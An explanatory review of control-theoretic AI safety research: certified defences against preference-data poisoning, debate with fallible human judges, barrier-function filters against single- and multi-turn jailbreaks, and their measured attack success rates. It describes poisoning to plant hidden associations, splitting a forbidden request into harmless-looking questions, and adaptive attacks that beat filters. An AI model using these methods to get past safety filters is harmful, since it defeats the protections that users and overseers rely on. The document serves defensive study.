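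Each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on a single graphics processor that ran the models one after another. With enough processors to run all the models at once, it would take 0.3 seconds again but require the same amount of computation. Training only the last three layers made the vote up to six times faster, because the models could share the earlier layers, but it lowered the accuracy to 54 per cent and the median certificate to 163 examples.

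For preference tuning, Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of each of three models with DPO on parts of HH-RLHF. They used a run-off vote for stability and, for validity, treated the less safe answer in the data set as the harmful text. The table gives the average number of certified tokens.

| Model | Property | 1 corrupted pair | 5 corrupted pairs | 9 corrupted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | stability | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
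| Gemma2-2B | stability | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | stability | 8.0 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| OLMo-1B | validity | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | validity | 20.5 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | validity | 25.4 | 21.8 | 8.6 |

The eight stable tokens, about half a sentence, are thus guaranteed only against a single corrupted pair. The validity figures are better, and a joint certificate for 100 prompts raises them to at least 21 tokens for nine corrupted pairs. The joint certificate is tighter because the attacker must corrupt the same shards for all the prompts, even though the most useful shards differ between prompts. However, validity rules out only the exact text specified in advance, so the same harmful advice in other words would need its own certificate.

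Some of the stability may also come from models that have learned little. Ghitu and Wicker found that, with five-token phrases, later parts of an answer were often easier to certify because the models tended to fall back on the same stock refusal. Small shards made this more common.

The paper concludes that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, is much more secure than DPO. Its experiments do not compare the two on equal terms. Supervised fine-tuning was tested on tool calls, with 500 shards and a limited set of possible answers, while the DPO models had 20 shards and wrote free text. With 20 shards, no certificate could have covered more than nine corrupted examples.

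Voting also helps against more corruption than the certificates cover. Ghitu and Wicker corrupted 10 per cent of the preference pairs to plant a hidden association with a topic or company, far more than 20 shards are guaranteed to withstand. The most successful attack worked 49 per cent of the time on a single model and 6 per cent on the ensemble. These figures are for one known attack, and an attacker who knew about the vote might do better. Each model in the ensemble also trained for only 250 steps, against 5,000 for the single model, so it had less opportunity to learn the association.

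### Mistakes that people share

If raters everywhere prefer the longer answer, every shard contains the same bias, and all 500 models may vote for it. *Cognitive Science*, part of UK AISI's research agenda, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error. The problem gets worse when raters lack information available to the model, for example when they judge code but can't tell whether it runs.

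One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. In the theoretical version, a very long procedure would break a hard question down into many small ones and ask people each of them. The debate follows only the disputed parts of this procedure, so a person has to answer only a few. Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI asked what happens if some of those answers are wrong. He assumes that

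people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions, drawn from a distribution μ

and that nobody knows which questions these are.

In his protocol, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions, and he chooses the human answer to any marked question that comes up. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every set of errors of that size. It is unclear whether this still holds when their computing power is limited.

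Suppose there are 100 equally likely questions and Alice's claim rests on three of them. If she needs all three answers, Bob can defeat her at ε = 1 per cent by changing one. If any two are enough, she wins at 1 per cent but loses at 2 per cent, because Bob can then change two answers. This is a worst-case game like those for controllers, and ε limits the number of errors much as k limited the number of disturbances in resilience.

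Bob's list of marked questions would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests storing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking it about each question as it comes up. Cliff returns to its stored state every time, so its answers stay consistent. The judge can sample questions from μ to check that Cliff does not mark too many. But Cliff would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid this.

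He also points out that the meaning of ε depends on μ, which could be the distribution of questions that people normally answer or the distribution that arises once trained debaters choose the questions. Suppose people are wrong on 100 out of a million ordinary questions. If the debaters learn to steer towards those 100, the judge is wrong every time, although ε is 0.01 per cent on the ordinary distribution. Imitation learning has the same problem with states that no demonstration covers. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

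In the discussion of Irving's proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known correct answer. He also doubted that many claims would survive the protocol. In his analogy, an oracle that knows which programs eventually stop replaces the person, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can mark all of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove the answer without the oracle. This assumes that Bob chooses his list after hearing the claim, as he does in the version with Cliff.

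Irving replied that putting more resources into a question, such as by giving a team of experts more time, sometimes yields a more accurate answer. If μ is known, comparing these answers with ordinary ones gives some information about ε. Otherwise, he would raise ε until the debate stopped being useful for the task and then lower it slightly, an option he described as not amazing. This value shows how much error the protocol can tolerate and still be useful, but people may be wrong more often than that. He did not address the analogy with the oracle, which applies to any claim that depends on a few unusual questions.

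## Conversations with language models as controlled systems, 2023 to 2026

Errors in labels and comparisons affect a language model during training. After the model is released, users affect it through their messages. Some are jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. In the control version of this problem, the state x is the text so far, or the numbers the model computes from it. The user's message is the disturbance w, and the controller is a filter that changes what the model writes.

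Since a message has no obvious size to bound, researchers leave messages unrestricted and try to keep the state out of an unsafe set. Harmful text has no formula like the pole's |x| > 2, so they usually train a classifier on examples labelled by people or other programs. They then use its score h as a barrier function, with h ≥ 0 for text that counts as safe.

The user sends nothing while the model writes an answer token by token, so the user's message only sets the initial state of the run. It takes several turns for the user to become an opponent who sees each answer before choosing the next message.

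### Filtering the next token

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, put a barrier filter between a language model, Llama 3, and its output. A second, smaller model called RoBERTa evaluates the text. In discrete time, the usual barrier condition is

h(text with the new token) ≥ (1 − α) × h(text so far), with α between 0 and 1

Suppose the text so far scores 0.5 and α is 0.2, so the score may fall to 0.4 but no lower. With three candidates for the next token, the filter removes the one that breaks the condition and rescales the other probabilities:

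| Candidate | Probability | Score of the text with it | Probability after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.45 | 60% |
| C | 20% | 0.6 | 40% |

A simpler filter that removed only tokens with negative scores would have kept A. Under the barrier condition, the score after k tokens is at least 0.8ᵏ × 0.5, so it never becomes negative.

This proof requires at least one acceptable candidate at every step. A sentence can reach a point where every likely continuation is bad, just as the pole can lean so far that full force can't keep it from falling. A proper barrier would already be negative at that point, but a classifier that evaluates only the present text may still give it a good score. *RBCBF* combines barrier control with rollback, which returns to an earlier point in the text and continues differently from there.

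Miyaoka and Inoue report that their filter reduced the number of interventions needed. Their later paper, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), stresses that the filter is an add-on and that the language model needs no further training. However, the guarantee covers only the evaluating model's score, so a harmful text that this model rates as safe passes the filter.

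### Steering through the first token

Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, apply control inside the model. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. Through a mechanism called attention, one token's list influences the others. Silvestre et al. treat the layers as continuous time, so each list moves along a curve. A classifier measures how toxic the last token's list is, and the margin h is a threshold γ minus this toxicity. The controller changes only the first token, and they prove that any function meeting mild assumptions is then a control barrier function.

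The first token affects the last one only through attention, so the control changes how fast h speeds up or slows down. A car's brake works the same way, since it acts on the speed and only through the speed on the distance to the car ahead. The filter therefore has to keep

h₁ = (rate of change of h) + αh

non-negative. With α = 0.5, a margin of 0.4 that shrinks at a rate of 0.1 gives h₁ = 0.1, which is acceptable. A margin of 0.1 that shrinks equally fast gives −0.05, and a run that starts there is outside the guarantee.

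A state can satisfy this condition and still come arbitrarily close to the threshold, where a small modelling error would take it across. In October 2026, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov*, proposed a filter that keeps a fixed distance ε from the threshold. It uses a function that becomes infinite at that distance,

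V(h) = log(h/(h − ε))

and makes V decay towards its value at a target margin h_c. This translates into a minimum rate of change for h. With ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and a decay rate of 2:

| Margin h | Minimum rate of change of h |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.28 |

Singh and colleagues prove that if h starts above ε and its initial rate of change meets this minimum, h never falls below the smaller of its starting value and h_c. The proof assumes a twice differentiable classifier and a controller with unlimited force that acts at every instant. The guarantee holds only while the state stays in a region where the first token can influence the toxicity score. Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada had shown that at any given state, almost every choice of attention parameters allows the first token to move the last one in every direction. But the exceptional parameter choices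 may differ from state to state, so Singh and colleagues require a separate check for each trained model.

The theorem accounts for the user's message only through the starting state. It does not cover a prompt that starts with h below 0.1 or with h falling too fast, and a hostile user would look for such a prompt. The paper allows for a bounded disturbance, but that disturbance is an error in the filter's own intervention.

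The experiment used a model with two tokens, each a point on a circle, and defined toxicity by the angle between the second token and a fixed safe direction. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the ordinary barrier filter. No run crossed the threshold, but 1.3 per cent broke the margin of 0.1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the program updates the control only at discrete instants. The extra margin required a control effort of 24.2, compared with 0.43 for the ordinary filter. When an adversary disturbed the control by up to 0.1, 18 per cent of runs crossed the threshold with the new filter and 55 per cent with the ordinary one. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models.

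### Barriers learned from hidden states

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, tested a barrier filter on language models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. It acts on the hidden state, the list of numbers for the current token at a middle layer. Their method, BarrierSteer, has three steps:

1. Take answers that people or an automated classifier have labelled safe or unsafe, run the model on them, and record the hidden state at every token. Each state gets the label of the whole answer.
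2. Train small neural networks b₁, b₂ and so on, so that all of them are non-negative on safe states and at least one is negative on every unsafe state.
3. While the model writes, evaluate the barriers at each token. If one is negative, replace the last movement of the hidden state by the nearest movement u for which ∇b·u + αb ≥ 0.

In a simple example, the hidden state has two numbers and the barrier is b = 1 − (first number). If the state moves from (0.5, 0) to (1.2, 0.3), b becomes −0.2. With α = 0.01, the first number must then be at least 0.002 below its old value, so the filter puts the state at (0.498, 0.3). The second number keeps its new value because it doesn't affect b. If the first number had instead moved from 1.5 to 1.6, the filter would put it at 1.494, which is still unsafe because a state that starts outside the safe set returns to it only gradually.

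To enforce several barriers at once, the method combines them into

B = −(1/κ) × log(e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂) + …)

which is never larger than the smallest of them. With κ = 100 and 14 barriers that all equal 0.1, B is 0.074. The theorem says that a state with B ≥ 0 stays in the safe set, and that a state outside approaches it exponentially. It assumes that the barriers are smooth and that over one step the hidden state moves as the filter prescribes.

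Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 categories of harm in the data set WildGuardMix and tested the model Qwen2-1.5B on new prompts. Without a filter, 22.77 per cent of its answers were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.74 per cent on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.86 per cent. With linear functions in place of the neural networks, the rate was 2.89 per cent, so the curved boundaries helped. Harmful answers were identified by an automated classifier, which the paper also lists as a possible source of training labels. If the same classifier was used for both, the barriers were not trained to block any kind of harm it overlooks, and the results do not count it.

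A second experiment used deliberate attacks. The training data came from nine known attack methods, and the test applied the same methods to different harmful requests. The test also added a tenth attack, absent from the training data, which adapted by optimising its prompts against the defended model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Nine known attacks, no defence | Nine known attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
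|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

The adaptive attack is the closest to the worst case studied in control theory, and it still succeeded against Gemma more than half the time. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 0.3 cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 1 per cent, but it also increased the share of harmless requests the model refused in a test of excessive caution from 29 to 70 per cent.

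Three of the four models kept their other abilities, but Qwen2-1.5B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9 to 13.0 per cent even at the lower setting. Tran and colleagues nevertheless describe the models' other abilities as preserved. The filter adds 2.4 milliseconds for each token it corrects, while the closest earlier method needed at least 140.

### From hidden states to text

The 53 per cent for Gemma is compatible with the theorem. The barrier may give a harmful state a positive score, in which case the filter never acts. Even if the state is on the safe side of the barrier, the remaining layers and the random choice of a token may still produce a harmful word. The proof also assumes that the next hidden state follows the prescribed movement, but that state depends on the word chosen. Tran and colleagues concede that their guarantees depend on accurate barriers and apply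 to latent representations "rather than providing strict worst-case guarantees for generated text".

Verifying the finished network, as researchers do for neural controllers, would not close this gap. Verification works for controllers because the property to prove, that a Lyapunov function decreases, is a formula. A verifier could prove that the output of BarrierSteer's network is positive throughout some region of hidden states, but proving that these states lead only to harmless text would require a definition of harmless text that doesn't come from the same labels.

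Dense data replace such a definition for barriers learned from safe demonstrations, and they could do the same here if harmfulness changed slowly from one hidden state to the next. But a hidden state of Qwen2-1.5B has 1,536 numbers, and covering every combination of just two values for each would take about 10⁴⁶² examples.

### A barrier across the whole dialogue

A user who splits a forbidden request into six harmless-looking questions can defeat a filter that checks each message separately. If each question raises a risk score by 0.15, and the filter blocks only messages that raise it by more than 0.2, all six pass and the score reaches 0.9. A filter that keeps the total from exceeding 0.5 would block the fourth question.

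Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, describe a dialogue by a state that changes with every turn. A neural barrier function detects and filters harmful messages before the dialogue leaves a set of safe states. The goal is invariance, meaning that a dialogue that starts in the safe set always stays in it.

Invariance is easier to achieve here than for the pole because the filter receives w before it acts and can block it. If it blocks every message that would take the state out of the safe set, the state stays inside, by induction over the turns. The difficulty is that this argument assumes the learned model correctly predicts where each message leads and the learned set contains only safe dialogues.

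Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested the dialogue barrier as one of several existing defences for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran seven automated attack methods that spread a harmful request over several turns, each with the same 120 harmful goals. The table gives the share of goals the attacks achieved. The last column shows the results for their own defence, TRACE, which has the model write out signs of manipulation and weigh innocent and hostile readings of the conversation before each answer.

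| Attack method | No defence | Dialogue barrier | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% | 19.2% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% | 14.2% |
| FITD | 80.8% | 74.2% | 20.0% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% | 20.8% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% | 21.7% |
| Average | 74.9% | 50.6% | 14.5% |

The average of 50.6 per cent understates the problem, because an attacker can choose the method. Against the most effective of the seven methods, the barrier lowered the success rate only from 98.3 to 87.4 per cent. It also reduced the share of full answers from 93.2 to 82.5 per cent on one of two sets of harmless but sensitive requests.

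The comparison is not quite fair to the barrier. Miah and colleagues were promoting TRACE, a rival method that has no theorem, and had trained it on conversations from five of the seven attacks. They used a released version of the barrier, trained on dialogues from GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model by another company, so the barrier's equation for the dialogue described a different system. TRACE still did better on FITD and AMA, the two attacks missing from its training data. The test shows that this barrier doesn't transfer reliably, but it doesn't show how well a barrier fitted to Llama would have done.

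### When refusing is not safe

All these filters treat a refusal or a bland answer as safe. This assumption fails when a language model drives a car, because refusing to steer near an obstacle causes a crash. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) replaces refusal with a search for an action that leads back to safety.

One method treats what a language model reads as the state and defines the unsafe set by outcomes in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget, so nobody has to label text. It uses the value function V of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which here gives the smallest safety margin that occurs if every action from now on is the best possible.

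Suppose a shopping assistant has a budget of $50, a cart with items for $40, $35, $20 and $10, and time to remove two of them before checkout. Removing the $40 and $35 items leaves $30, a margin of $20. If it removes the $10 item first, the best second choice leaves $55, which is $5 over budget. A filter that checks only one step ahead finds that the total falls in both cases. A filter based on the value function blocks the removal of the $10 item, because the best margin still possible after that is −$5, and removes the $40 item instead.

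For realistic tasks, nobody can compute V exactly. Pandya and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model, ReGuard, to estimate it by trial and error in a simulator. The safe set has an exact definition, but they do not prove that the learned estimate matches it. In simulated driving from text descriptions, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs, compared with 39.5 per cent for GPT-5 with little time to reason, the best general-purpose model they tried, and 85.2 per cent for a controller with access to the true positions. ReGuard detected only 56 per cent of the actions from which it would fail to recover, whereas a sound method would detect all. In the shopping test it stayed within budget for seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training for the task.

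In a third experiment, ReGuard could influence the car only by giving spoken-style advice to a driver, which another language model simulated. ReGuard received the correct action and just had to put it into words. The share of failed runs fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent with an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent with one that ignored everything except urgent warnings. How real people would respond is unknown.

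### The dispute over formal guarantees

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He thinks much current research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to compare and may not hold for the next model. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from circuits to society, and wants the controller at each layer to guarantee something that the layer above can build on, similar to the way small-gain tests combine machines.

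Perrier's worked example links training to behaviour. The parameters follow θ⁺ = θ − u + noise, where u is the training update, and a safety score y = c·θ + noise measures the result. Standard theory then gives the best estimate of θ from the scores and the best update. Perrier calls this a toy model, and the score of a real network is far from linear in its parameters.

He answers several objections. One is that language models are too large and complex, and he replies that robust and stochastic control were developed for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can yield useful bounds. This reply is less convincing for hostile users, because he favours bounds that hold with high probability over absolute ones. Such a bound needs a probability distribution for the messages, and an attacker doesn't draw his messages from one.

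Another objection is that any formal objective will miss part of what people value, and that an AI system will exploit the difference. Perrier replies that this applies to every optimisation method, and that worst-case design can allow for a wrong objective. But that requires an estimate of how wrong the objective may be. Even for Sadigh's driver model this estimate was rough, and nobody has one for "harmful text".

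In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others propose a more ambitious programme. It requires a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The verification of the pole has the same parts, but the system here is much larger.

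In an essay from the same year, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objected that proofs are about symbols and that the most serious threats are too complex to model. For example, whether a DNA sequence is dangerous depends on what it does in a human body, which nobody can simulate in enough detail.

The framework partly accounts for this, because its guarantees are explicitly relative to the world model, and that model can include uncertainty. But, as with the pole, allowing for more uncertainty leaves fewer situations in which safety can be guaranteed. If a model of conversation had to allow that any answer might help somebody do harm, only a system that never answers would be provably safe.

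The objection is much weaker when the specification is about actions that a computer can check. Suppose a shopping assistant can pay only through a program that rejects every purchase above the remaining budget. A proof that this program works holds for every message a user could send, and it requires no model of the user, the conversation or the language model. It doesn't cover bad advice from the assistant.
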